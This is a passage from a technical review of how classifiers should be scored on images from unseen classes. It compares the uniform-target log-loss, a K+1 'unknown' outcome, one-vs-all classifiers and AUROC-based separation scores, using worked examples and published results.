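The minimax argument also doesn't lead to the uniform-target log-loss, L. L averages the log-losses for the known classes, while W takes the largest, so the two can rank non-uniform predictions in opposite orders.

In the ten-class example, the one-favourite prediction gives one class 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. A *one-exclusion* prediction instead gives nine classes about 0.111 each and the last class 0.000001.

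| Score | Uniform | One favourite | One exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss, L | 2.30 | 4.15 | 3.36 |
| Worst-case loss, W | 2.30 | 4.61 | 13.82 |

L gives a better score to the prediction that spreads its probability over nine classes, while W gives a better score to the one that assigns 0.91 to a single class, because its least likely class still has a probability of 0.01. An evaluator persuaded by the worst-case argument should therefore report W, though few people would want a score that depends only on the least likely class.

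Grünwald and Dawid's game does offer some support for L. If the forecaster and the opponent move at the same time, the opponent can't respond to the prediction, and its best strategy is the maximum-entropy distribution, which here means drawing each of the K classes with equal probability. L is the expected loss against this strategy, so it measures performance against an opponent who plays well without seeing the prediction. W measures performance against an opponent who sees the prediction first. In both versions of the game, the label has to be a known class.

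### Annotators who can only guess

Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, arrive at the uniform prediction without assuming an opponent. They start from how people build datasets. The creators of ImageNet, for example, had several annotators look at each image and kept it only if the annotators agreed on its class.

Wang and Aitchison turn this into a probability model. Each of S annotators independently labels an image, choosing class k with probability pₖ. If they all agree, the image enters the dataset with that label. If they disagree, its label is undefined and the image is left out. All S annotators choose class k with probability pₖ to the power S, so

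P(undefined) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ^S.

The uncertainty score is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable. If a classifier's output estimates how a single annotator would answer, a uniform output is therefore the clearest sign that the image has no proper label.

Wang and Aitchison give the example of a photograph of a radio that annotators have to label as a cat or a dog. The annotators have no doubt about how cat-like the radio is, but neither label is right, so they can only choose at random. Wang and Aitchison therefore class the uncertainty as aleatoric, not epistemic. On their account, a classifier that modelled the annotators' behaviour perfectly would still assign cat and dog a probability of 0.5 each.

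Their model also gives outliers a real log-loss, −log P(undefined), because "undefined" is an outcome with a probability. Earlier training methods used outlier penalties that couldn't be interpreted as log-losses, which made them hard to combine with Bayesian inference over a network's weights.

However, this loss behaves very differently from L. The table compares them on the ten-class example, including the prediction that gave two classes nearly 0.5 each and the rest 0.000001.

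| Score | Uniform | One favourite | Two favourites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-target log-loss | 2.30 | 4.15 | 11.19 |
| −log P(undefined), 2 annotators | 0.11 | 1.77 | 0.69 |
| −log P(undefined), 10 annotators | 0.000 | 0.493 | 0.002 |

With two annotators, P(undefined) is 1 − Σ pₖ², so the loss ranks predictions in the same order as the squared distance from uniform. With the ten annotators Wang and Aitchison use, an even split between two classes scores almost as well as a uniform prediction over all ten classes, because ten people who are torn between horse and donkey will almost never all agree. The Bayesian account supports the uniform prediction as best, but gives little reason to penalize a classifier for ruling out frog.

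Wang and Aitchison tested the model with networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They used shrunken ImageNet photographs as training outliers and added a learned parameter to adjust for how common outliers are. They compared the model with a Bayesian network that saw no outliers and with Outlier Exposure on an ordinary network. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over six runs, for two kinds of test image that none of the networks had trained on.

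| Known classes | Test outliers | Bayesian, no outliers | Outlier Exposure | Wang and Aitchison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Textures | 89.39 | 88.21 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 90.42 | 93.33 | 97.27 |
| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 75.97 | 75.15 | 85.07 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 81.04 | 77.85 | 89.66 |

Their method beats the runner-up in every row by about 4 to 9 points. But it differs from Outlier Exposure both in its loss for outliers and in averaging over many possible sets of weights. The comparison can't separate these two effects, so it doesn't show that the annotator model is a better account of outliers than the uniform target.

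The zebra is a problem for this account as well. People who had to call a zebra a cat, a dog or a horse would nearly all say horse, so the model would treat their consensus as a sign that "horse" is a well-defined label. Wang and Aitchison avoid this by assuming that annotators have instructions to answer at random when an image fits no class. Annotators who followed those instructions would spread their answers evenly, even for a zebra. But the even spread would then come from the instructions, so the model can't be used to justify it.

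### Training towards the uniform prediction

The uniform target has a practical argument in its favour too, which is that networks trained on it get better at detecting outliers. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) adds a penalty to the ordinary log-loss, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the network's predictions on out-of-distribution samples. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) adopts the same target for classifiers and takes its outliers from an existing dataset. *Towards Trustworthy Dataset Distillation* (2023) writes the combined objective in a form equivalent to

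average log-loss on known classes + λ × average L on outliers,

where λ sets the weight of the outliers.

No training set can contain every kind of outlier. The 2017 paper notes that its penalty would ideally need samples of almost infinitely many types. Its experiments with small networks suggest that outliers close to the training data could be more effective, so it trains a second network to generate them. Outlier Exposure instead trains on one collection of outliers and relies on the network generalizing to others. The 2018 paper reports that it does generalize to test outliers from datasets kept separate from the training outliers. The method still needs suitable data, which must be "scraped or curated or downloaded", according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

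This success shows that the uniform target is useful, but not that it is the right belief about a zebra. A detector needs predictions on outliers to differ from those on known classes, and a uniform prediction is convenient because confident classifiers rarely produce one on familiar inputs.

Training a network to lower L on outliers also complicates later evaluation. A low L on a different set of outliers shows that the training carried over, but this is partly a check on the training objective, so it can't be independent evidence that uniform predictions are desirable. Comparisons with other networks can also be misleading. Suppose two three-class networks each give their top class a probability of at least 0.95 on every known input. One was trained towards uniform predictions and outputs 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 on zebras, while the other outputs 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The first looks better because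 its L is 1.10 rather than 1.24, but a threshold of 0.8 on the maximum probability separates zebras from known animals perfectly for both networks.

Even ideal training doesn't always lead to uniform predictions on outliers. Suppose a group of images look alike to the network, and half are horses with the correct label while half are outliers. With λ = 1, the training objective for this group is

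−½ log p_horse + ½ L(p).

This is a cross-entropy whose target is ½ + ⅙ = 0.667 for horse and 0.167 for each of the other two classes, and it is lowest when the prediction equals that target. The network should therefore assign horse a probability of 0.667 for both the outliers and the real horses in the group, although without the outliers the probability for the real horses would have approached 1. The 2017 paper warns that its penalty might degrade classification performance, and this loss of confidence is one way the penalty can raise ordinary log-loss.

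### Early experiments with unseen classes

Researchers were looking for near-uniform predictions before these training methods appeared. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained networks with three hidden layers of 200 units on the MNIST digits and tested them on NotMNIST, which contains letters in images of the same size. They had no true probabilities to compare with, but expected predictions to be "closer to uniform" on the letters than on the digits. This is a weaker requirement than uniform predictions, because a network can meet it while still being fairly confident about letters.

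Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared ensembles of different sizes with Monte Carlo dropout, which averages many predictions from one network while randomly switching off some of its units. Both methods had low entropy on digits. On letters, the ensembles' entropy rose much faster as they added networks, while dropout still produced a cluster of predictions with entropy near zero. They found a similar contrast when they trained on house numbers and tested on the objects in CIFAR-10. In a third test, they trained ensembles only on ImageNet's dogs, and uncertainty on the other classes again improved with ensemble size. They presented the entropies as histograms, which show the direction of the change but don't give an average to compare with the maximum of log K.

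El-Laham, Dalmasso and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles*, do report averages, and for a harder test. They trained networks of the same size on every MNIST digit except 4. They then measured entropy on the training digits, on the 4s and on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. Their method, DGME, learns how much weight to give each network in an ensemble. They compared it with a deep ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a mixture density network, which is a single network that outputs a mixture of distributions. The results below are averages over ten runs.

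| Method | Known digits | Digit 4 | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture density network | 0.019 | 0.192 | 0.663 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.012 | 0.180 | 0.714 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.012 | 0.180 | 0.706 |
| DGME | 0.015 | 0.193 | 0.698 |

With nine known classes, a uniform prediction would have an entropy of 2.20. DGME's average entropy on the 4s is 0.193, or 9% of that, which is about the entropy of a prediction that gives one digit 97% and spreads the rest evenly. Even on clothing, DGME's average entropy is equivalent to giving one digit about 86% and spreading the rest in the same way. Individual predictions may not look like this, because a mixture of very confident and very uncertain predictions could produce the same averages.

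El-Laham and colleagues conclude that DGME's uncertainty estimates are appropriate, since entropy is lowest on the training digits, slightly higher on the 4s and highest on clothing. All four methods produce this order, but they all fail badly on the 4s when scored by distance from uniform. The differences between their scores are too small to matter given the variation between runs.

The known digits came from the training data, where networks tend to be more confident than on new images, so the gap between known digits and 4s may be smaller in practice. El-Laham and colleagues also averaged the entropies of the sampled predictions, which leaves out disagreement between the networks. For the earlier pair of networks, one 90% sure that the zebra was a horse and the other 90% sure that it was a dog, the average entropy is 0.39, but the entropy of the averaged prediction is 0.86. The ensembles'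 entropy on the 4s could have been higher if it had been calculated from the averaged prediction, which is the more common method and the one Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used.

### Unseen classes that resemble known ones

A handwritten 4 can look a lot like a 9, so it isn't obvious that a network trained without 4s should treat all nine remaining digits as equally likely. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested an ensemble on letters, the networks' predictions agreed most for the letter I, which resembles a 1, and agreed less for letters that look unlike any digit.

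Critics of the uniform ideal can argue that an unseen class's resemblance to a known class is useful information. A toll booth classifier that was never trained on pickup trucks will usually do better by labeling one a truck than by choosing at random between truck, frog and ship. Liu and colleagues accept that non-uniform predictions make sense in such cases. Grünwald and Dawid's theorem also supports the objection, because a forecaster who can rule out some label distributions may be able to make a prediction with a better worst case than the uniform one.

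A defender of the uniform ideal can argue that classes that look alike may need very different treatment. A classifier trained only on edible mushrooms might see a poisonous species that resembles one of them. It would be most confident where a mistake is most dangerous, and appearance alone wouldn't distinguish this case from the pickup truck case. The defender can also argue that confidence should match accuracy. Any answer on an unseen class is wrong, so accuracy is zero and confidence overstates it by the maximum probability. The uniform prediction minimizes this error, at 1/K.

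The critic might answer that the harm a mistake would cause should affect the decision rather than the probabilities. People who want to avoid poisoning can refuse to eat any mushroom that the classifier labels with less than 99.9% confidence. But this protects them only if the classifier's confidence falls below 99.9% on the poisonous species, so the critic also needs the classifier to be less confident on unseen classes. The remaining dispute is about how much less. The mushroom case is a good reason to avoid near-certainty, but a much weaker reason to give a pickup truck equal probabilities of being a frog and a truck.

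Unseen classes that resemble the training classes are also harder to recognise as unfamiliar. Liu and colleagues trained a plain network on CIFAR-10 and used its maximum probability to separate CIFAR-10 images from unfamiliar ones. The AUROC was 94.6% for house numbers but 89.3% for CIFAR-100, whose everyday objects include the pickup trucks. With their own method, the figures were 96.0% and 90.5%.

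For some inputs, a classifier can meet the uniform ideal only by doing worse on real digits. Some printed I's look exactly like a 1, and a classifier has to give identical images the same prediction. Suppose half of the plain vertical strokes in a test are digits and half are letters, and an evaluator scores the digits with log-loss and the letters with L. The best prediction for every stroke is then 0.55 for the digit 1 and 0.05 for each of the other nine digits, which gives an average score of 1.68. A uniform prediction would be perfect on the letters, but it would raise the log-loss on the real 1s from 0.60 to 2.30 and the average score to 2.30.

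## The case for making "unknown" an outcome of its own

A classifier with outputs only for the ten digits must divide all its probability among them, even for a vertical stroke that could be a 1 or the letter I. An extra output for "none of the known classes" lets it assign some probability to the image not being a digit. If half of such strokes are letters, the classifier can correctly give 0.5 to the digit 1 and 0.5 to the new output.

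### A log-loss over K + 1 outcomes

Let r be the probability of the extra outcome, and let pₖ be the probability of class k if the input belongs to a known class. The classifier then gives class k a probability of (1 − r)pₖ, and all K + 1 probabilities sum to 1. The log-loss is

- −log r for an input from an unseen class
- −log((1 − r)p_y) for an input from known class y.

Suppose classifiers A and B both gain an "unknown" output and are tested on the zebra again. A assigns "unknown" a probability of 0.7 and still puts 98% of the remainder on horse. B assigns it 0.1 and divides the remainder almost evenly. A's loss is 0.36 and B's is 2.30. The loss doesn't depend on how the remainder is divided, so A's output can show that a zebra looks like a horse without increasing its loss.

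The score is also proper. Suppose a fraction π of all photographs like this one come from unseen classes, and the others belong to known class k with probability qₖ. The expected loss is

−π log r − (1 − π) log(1 − r) − (1 − π) Σₖ qₖ log pₖ.

The first two terms are lowest when r = π and the last when p = q, so an honest report has the lowest expected loss. For the earlier photograph, which has an 80% chance of being familiar, the honest report is 0.56 for cat, 0.16 for dog, 0.08 for horse and 0.20 for unknown. The minimax forecaster had to spread that 0.20 over the three animals. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) derives the same optimum for classifiers trained with an extra "background" class.

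On a mixed test set, the total loss splits into a two-outcome log-loss for known against unseen on all inputs, and the ordinary log-loss on the known inputs. Evaluators can report the two parts separately. Trivial predictions also no longer do well, since a classifier that always sets r to 1 has zero loss on zebras but infinite loss on cats.

### Turning an uncertainty score into a probability

Most classifiers have only K outputs, so an evaluator has to get r from another source. The usual method, reject-or-classify, computes a separate uncertainty score for each input and rejects the input if the score exceeds a threshold. This amounts to a forecast that sets r to 1 above the threshold and to 0 below it. *Unified Uncertainty Calibration* proves that the log-loss of this forecast is infinite if it rejects some known inputs or accepts some unseen ones. Rejecting some known inputs is practically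 guaranteed, because people commonly set the threshold to reject the 5% of them with the highest scores.

The paper's own method produces a graded r without using any examples of unseen classes:

1. Take a fresh validation set of images from the known classes and compute the uncertainty score of each.
2. Find the score that 95% of these images fall below.
3. Relabel the other 5% as class K + 1.
4. Fit a nonlinear function that converts the uncertainty score into an extra logit, by minimizing the log-loss on the relabelled set.
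5. For a new image, apply softmax to the K original logits (after temperature scaling) and the extra one.

The researchers tested this on ImageNet classifiers with four uncertainty scores, including KNN, the average distance to the nearest validation images in the network's internal representation, and the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average, which accounts for the spread of the data. They reported the error rate over all K + 1 outcomes, where an error on an unseen class means choosing a known one. They also reported the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy. NINCO contains unseen classes that look similar to ImageNet's, and the iNaturalist images should be easier to recognize as unfamiliar.

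| Test images | Uncertainty score | Error, threshold | Error, calibrated | ECE, threshold | ECE, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (known) | KNN | 27.4% | 27.1% | 7.3 | 6.5 |
| ImageNet (known) | Mahalanobis | 34.1% | 33.6% | 21.4 | 19.8 |
| NINCO (unseen) | KNN | 73.3% | 68.2% | 35.1 | 31.0 |
| NINCO (unseen) | Mahalanobis | 30.8% | 30.4% | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| iNaturalist (unseen) | KNN | 58.5% | 51.1% | 19.6 | 14.6 |
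| iNaturalist (unseen) | Mahalanobis | 16.5% | 14.3% | 7.3 | 5.3 |

Calibration helps in every row, though usually by much less than switching from KNN to Mahalanobis does on the unseen classes. Even after calibration, the KNN version assigns 68% of the NINCO images to a known class. Calibration also made some results worse elsewhere. For example, the KNN version's ECE on artistic renditions of known classes rose from 54.5 to 57.4.

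The relabelling step is harder to defend than the results. Every relabelled image comes from a known class, so the fitted r estimates whether an image is among the most unusual 5% of known images, not whether its class was missing from training. The new labels also depend only on whether the uncertainty score exceeds the threshold, so a completely flexible function would fit them best by jumping from r = 0 to r = 1 there, which is reject-or-classify again. The graded probabilities come from limits on the function's flexibility, and the results depend heavily on which function is used. With a linear function, the KNN version's error on iNaturalist falls to 34.9%, but its error on photographs of textures rises from 10.5% to 26.7%. With the nonlinear function, the error is 51.1% on iNaturalist and 9.3% on textures.

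The paper defines the log-loss over K + 1 outcomes, but its results tables contain only error and ECE. The tables also report each test set separately, so they can't show how well r would work on a mixture of known and unseen classes.

### A reject class or a uniform target

Instead of calibrating r afterwards, one can train the extra output on sample outliers. Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) argue in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that, when the outliers lie close to the known data, this works better than training towards uniform predictions.

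The argument concerns ReLU networks, which divide the input space into a finite number of regions. Within each region, every logit is a linear function of the input. Some regions extend to infinity, and far out in them the class whose logit rises fastest gets nearly all the probability. For example, if the input is a single number x and two classes have the logits 2x and x, the first class has a probability of 0.73 at x = 1 and 0.99995 at x = 10. Preventing this would require at least two classes to tie for the fastest-rising logit in every infinite region, and training on outliers near the data doesn't ensure that they do.

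A reject class only needs its logit to have the steepest slope. If that logit is 3x − 20, the class's probability is almost zero at x = 1 but 0.99995 at x = 30. The network still gives one class a probability near 1 far from its training data, but that class is now "unknown". Vernekar and colleagues admit that they can't guarantee training will find such a solution.

They tested the idea on points in a plane. The two known classes were clusters at (−10, 0) and (10, 0), and everything more than three standard deviations from both centres counted as OOD. They trained on outliers close to the clusters and tested on a square from −50 to 50 in each direction. The network trained towards uniform predictions assigned high confidence to many distant points, while the one with a reject class classified the test outliers as unknown. When the training outliers came from the whole square, both methods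 worked and neither was clearly better.

Photographs have a limited range of pixel values, so the argument about infinity doesn't apply to them directly. Vernekar and colleagues expect classifiers to be highly confident far from the data there too, but they demonstrate this only in toy experiments. The 2017 paper that introduced the uniform target reported that a reject class did worse in image experiments. Vernekar and colleagues think this may be because the outliers generated for that paper didn't surround the data properly. Bitterwolf and colleagues later compared several methods that learn from outliers, including the uniform target and the reject class, and found that they performed similarly when trained in the same way.

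The outputs still carry different information. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that ideal training towards uniform predictions gives class k a probability of

(1 − π)qₖ + π/K,

where π is again the probability that the input is an outlier. The earlier prediction of 0.667 for horse and 0.167 each for cat and dog, for images that were half horses and half outliers, could therefore also describe a familiar but blurry animal. With a fourth outcome, the mixed images get 0.5 for horse and 0.5 for unknown, while the blurry animal keeps its three probabilities and has r = 0. Someone deciding whether to ask for a sharper photograph or call a zoologist would want to know which it was.

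### One-vs-all classifiers

A classifier can also express "none of the above" without an extra output. Padhy, Nado and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers*, replace softmax with K separate yes-or-no questions. The probability that the input belongs to class k is

sₖ = 1/(1 + exp(−zₖ)),

and these probabilities don't have to sum to 1. In the earlier example, softmax gave the same prediction for the logits 2, 1 and 0 as for −8, −9 and −10. The one-vs-all probabilities are 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50 in the first case and all below 0.0004 in the second, so the low logits now count as evidence against all three animals.

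The training loss adds −log s_y for the true class y to −log(1 − sⱼ) for every other class j. An evaluator could apply the same loss to a zebra by treating all K answers as "no". To get probabilities for K + 1 exclusive outcomes, one can treat the answers as independent and rule out every combination with more than one "yes". The probability of "none" is then

r = 1/(1 + Σₖ exp(zₖ)),

which is the result of adding a logit fixed at zero to an ordinary softmax. It is 0.08 for the first set of logits and 0.9995 for the second. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) also uses one-vs-all learning so that, on an OOD input, the OOD class has a high probability and every known class a low one.

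Padhy and colleagues found that one-vs-all training gave a higher AUROC than softmax. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it raised the AUROC from 73.3% to 84.5% against CIFAR-100 images and from 70.3% to 89.3% against house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as the known classes, the gains were much smaller, from 80.0% to 80.2% against CIFAR-10 and from 64.2% to 67.0% against house numbers. A version that bases each answer on the distance to a learned class centre had a lower AUROC than softmax in all four tests. Padhy and colleagues explain that this version also gives low confidence to known images it misclassifies, which makes them hard to tell from unfamiliar ones.

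One-vs-all training doesn't guarantee low scores on unseen classes. Every training image belongs to exactly one known class, so the network is never trained on an image that belongs to none of them. Its horse output is trained only to distinguish horses from cats and dogs, and may well be high for a zebra.

### The ideal r depends on how common unseen classes are

The main cost of the extra outcome is that nobody can give it the right probability from the image alone. Suppose a photograph's appearance is nine times as likely among unseen classes as among known ones. This number is the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the photograph comes from an unseen class are

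r/(1 − r) = likelihood ratio × s/(1 − s),

where s is the share of all inputs that come from unseen classes.

| Share of unseen inputs | Ideal r at a likelihood ratio of 9 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.083 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 |

Assuming the wrong share of unseen inputs can greatly increase a classifier's expected loss. If it reports a 0.90 probability of "unknown" for such photographs when only 1% of inputs are unseen, the known-or-unseen part of its expected loss on them is 2.12. Reporting the correct probability, 0.083, would reduce that part to 0.29.

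The share of unseen inputs can also reverse a comparison between classifiers. Suppose classifier C gives r = 0.9 on every unseen input and 0.3 on every known one, while classifier D gives 0.5 and 0.05. If half the test inputs are unseen, C's average known-or-unseen loss is 0.23 and D's is 0.37, so C is better. If 1% are unseen, C's loss is 0.35 and D's is 0.06, so D is better. AUROC doesn't depend on the share, and it is 100% for both classifiers because each gives every unseen input a higher r than any known one.

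A defender can reply that ordinary log-loss has the same property. A classifier of scans should give a rare disease a lower probability than a common one with the same symptoms, and nobody considers this a fault of the score. But training data usually indicate roughly how common the known diseases are, whereas they contain no information about how often a new one will turn up. Test sets don't help much, because their designers choose the mix of known and new diseases.

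If the share is known, multiplying the odds by the new value of s/(1 − s) and dividing by the old one corrects the probability, here from 0.90 to 0.083. This is the same as adding one constant to the extra logit for every input. An evaluator could therefore make the comparison fair by announcing the share in advance and letting every classifier make this adjustment. The result would still apply only to that share, so an evaluator who doesn't know how common unseen classes will be should report the loss at several shares.

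### Outliers missing from the training sample

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, object to learning a "None" class at all. It isn't clear whether the class should contain every possible array of pixels or only natural images. A finite sample can't cover the diversity of the class, and they argue that a model able to represent it would have to be much more complex.

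Each experiment used three datasets. A network learned to distinguish the first dataset from the second, which served as the outliers, and was then tested on distinguishing the first from the third. It was almost always right on the two datasets it had trained with, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the third dataset supplied the outliers. Half the test images were outliers, so guessing would get 50%. An evaluation that used the same kind of outlier for training and testing would not have revealed this failure.

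This is strong evidence against trusting a reject class on outliers unlike those it was trained on, although the network tested only separated known images from outliers and didn't also classify the known ones. The other methods weren't reliable either. ODIN, the best of them on large images, averaged less than 80%. It adjusts the image slightly and thresholds a temperature-scaled maximum probability.

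One reply is to generate better outliers. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation* (2019), Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues trained a network to compress images into a few numbers and reconstruct them. They made some outliers by changing training images in directions that the network associates with unrealistic images, and others by reconstructing images from unusual combinations of the compressed numbers. A digit classifier with a reject class trained on these outliers had an AUROC of 99.6% for telling digits from handwritten letters. Training a classifier to give uniform predictions on outliers from a generating network gave 93.0%, and ODIN gave 94.4%. The reject-class classifier's accuracy on digits fell only from 99.0% to 98.9%. The letters weren't used in training, so the reject class did generalize here. But these are tiny grey images, and Shafaei and colleagues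 found that every method they tested was much less accurate on larger, more varied ones.

A better reply is that the K + 1 log-loss doesn't require a reject class learned from outliers, since r can come from a distance, the outputs of one-vs-all classifiers or any other uncertainty score. If a learned reject class misses a type of outlier and gives it r = 0.001, the loss is 6.9 per image. The score therefore shows the failure, as long as the test set includes outliers of a kind the classifier wasn't trained on.

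### Open-set evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Open-set recognition means identifying known classes and rejecting everything else. Several recent papers on this task compute probabilities for an unknown outcome but use or evaluate them in other ways. *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) includes OpenMax, an older method that adjusts a network's outputs to give "unknown" its own probability. OpenMax rejects an image if "unknown" is the most likely outcome or if the highest probability is below a threshold. *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026) estimates how many unknown classes there are and uses the negative log-likelihood over the known and estimated unknown classes together as a training loss.

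*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) comes closer to the K + 1 forecast. It uses Bayes' rule to compute a probability for each known identity and for "unknown", with the share of unknowns set to 0.5 on all nine benchmarks. If the system accepts a face as Anna's, the probability of a mistake is the probability of "unknown" plus the probabilities of all the other known people. If it rejects the face, the probability of a mistake is the total for all the known people.

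Erlygin and colleagues mainly measured how well these risks rank wrong decisions ahead of correct ones, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. On one face-recognition benchmark, the plain sum of the risks scored 0.44. Tuning the weights on validation data and adding a penalty for rejecting poor-quality images raised this to 0.83. The gain suggests that the original probabilities were a poor guide to which decisions were wrong, although the weights were tuned for a measure that doesn't count all mistakes equally. They also used calibration error to check a version of the combined risk converted into a probability of error, but this checks only one number per decision, not the whole K + 1 forecast.

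Other evaluations use only a threshold. *SmoothOperator* (2026) keeps the probabilities for the known classes separate from a score that decides whether to reject the image. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification* (2026) does the same for recordings of brain activity, with four known seizure types and four unknown ones. It requires at least 12 patients for each known type and reserves rarer types for the unknown group. If treated as forecasts, these yes-or-no rejections have the same infinite log-loss problem as reject-or-classify. But the seizure benchmark sets its threshold using only recordings of known types, so it doesn't need an estimate of how often the rare types occur, which a calibrated r would need.

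## The case for scoring only the separation of known and unseen classes

A detector like the one in the seizure benchmark only has to flag recordings of unfamiliar types, so it needs a score that is higher on unseen classes than on known ones. The score doesn't have to be close to an ideal prediction or to the true probability of "unknown". The standard evaluation of OOD detection also measures only how well an uncertainty score separates the two groups, regardless of the score's actual values.

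### AUROC and the false-positive rate

Researchers train a classifier on the known classes, then compute its uncertainty score on new inputs from those classes and on out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) describes the task as binary classification, in which a detector flags an input as OOD when its score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of known-class inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate.

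Suppose we run the cat, dog and horse classifier on nine new photographs and use predictive entropy as its uncertainty score. Five photographs show known animals and have entropies of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.40 and 0.90. Four show unseen animals and have entropies of 0.30, 0.60, 0.90 and 1.05.

| Flag entropies above | Unseen animals flagged | Known animals flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
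| 0.50 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.15 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 5 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold, and the AUROC is the area under it. This area equals the probability that a random unseen input scores higher than a random known one, counting ties as half, so we can also calculate it by comparing pairs. The unseen animal at 0.30 outscores three known ones, the one at 0.60 outscores four, the one at 0.90 outscores four and ties with the fifth, and the one at 1.05 outscores all five. The total is 3 + 4 + 4.5 + 5 = 16.5 out of 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 82.5%.

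Researchers also report the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. They lower the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the unseen inputs, then measure the share of known inputs it also flags. With only four unseen animals, the detector has to flag all four to reach 95%. It then also flags two of the five known animals, so the false-positive rate is 40%.

This second number depends on which group counts as positive, while the AUROC is 82.5% either way. If the known animals are the positives, the detector has to accept at least 95% of them, which here means all five. It then also accepts three of the four unseen animals, a false-positive rate of 75%.

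### What an evaluator no longer has to decide

Scoring only the separation avoids the dispute over what a classifier should predict for a pickup truck or a poisonous mushroom. A classifier may call the pickup a truck with 60% confidence, as long as it is more confident about the kinds of trucks it was trained on. In El-Laham and colleagues' tests, average entropy was more than ten times as high on the unseen digit 4 as on familiar digits. The predictions for the 4s were still far from uniform, but a separation score only measures how often a 4 has higher entropy than a familiar digit.

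Trivial predictions also score no better than chance on the AUROC. A classifier that gives each animal a probability of one third on every photograph has a perfect uniform-target log-loss on zebras, but all its scores are tied, so its AUROC is 50%. Unlike the uniform-target log-loss, the AUROC also has the same scale for any number of classes.

The uncertainty score doesn't have to be a probability either. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, compared several scores for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. The distance to the nearest training images in a network's internal representation had an average AUROC of 89.7%, and the variance of predictions across five networks averaged 88.3%. Calculating a log-loss would require converting the distance or variance into a probability first. Ray's own method reached 94.8%, but he trained its last stage on 5,000 house-number images, and one of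 his three test sets came from the same collection.

Finally, the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so an evaluator can double the entropies, square them or divide them by log K without changing it. Rescaling the logits, however, can change the order. Suppose one photograph has the logits 4, 4 and 0, and another has 2.5, 0 and 0. Their entropies are 0.74 and 0.50. Dividing the logits by a temperature of 4 changes the entropies to 1.02 and 1.05, so the second photograph becomes the more uncertain. Temperature scaling can therefore change a classifier's AUROC without changing its predicted classes.

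### The best score is a likelihood ratio

Separation has no ideal prediction, but it does have an ideal score. Let p_known(x) and p_unseen(x) be the probability densities of an input x among known and unseen inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933 about testing hypotheses, implies that the best score is the likelihood ratio

p_unseen(x) / p_known(x).

The proof is short. Choose a positive number t and flag every input whose ratio exceeds t. Flagging an input x adds p_unseen(x) to the true-positive rate and p_known(x) to the false-positive rate, so it changes the quantity

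true-positive rate − t × false-positive rate

by p_unseen(x) − t p_known(x). This is positive exactly when the ratio exceeds t. The rule flags all the inputs that increase the quantity and none that decrease it, so no other rule can have a larger value. A rule with the same false-positive rate or a lower one therefore can't have a higher true-positive rate.

This holds for every t, so no other score's ROC curve is higher at any point. The likelihood ratio therefore has the highest AUROC and the lowest false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate.

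Entropy can fall well short of this. Suppose every photograph belongs to one of three groups.

| Photograph | Share of known inputs | Share of unseen inputs | Likelihood ratio | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, ordinary-looking animal | 80% | 10% | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| Blurry animal | 18% | 30% | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| Striped, horse-shaped animal | 2% | 60% | 30 | 0.40 |

The likelihood ratio ranks the striped animals as most likely to belong to an unseen class and has an AUROC of 90%. Entropy ranks the blurry ones first, because the classifier gives cat and dog similar probabilities, and its AUROC is 80%. Flagging only the striped animals catches 60% of the unseen inputs and wrongly flags 2% of the known ones, while flagging only the blurry animals catches 30% and wrongly flags 18%.

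The ideal probability of "unknown" also rises with the likelihood ratio, whatever the share of unseen inputs, so a forecast over K + 1 outcomes that gives this probability ranks inputs in the best possible order. But a detector can rank inputs in the same order without giving the correct probability.

Paplhám and colleagues point out that the ratio depends only on the densities of the inputs, not on the classifier's loss or the true label probabilities. A system that couldn't tell a cat from a dog could therefore have a perfect AUROC, which is one reason to doubt that separation measures epistemic uncertainty. The ratio also depends on which unseen inputs the evaluator chooses. If mules replaced the zebras, stripes would no longer indicate an unseen class, and a different score would be best.

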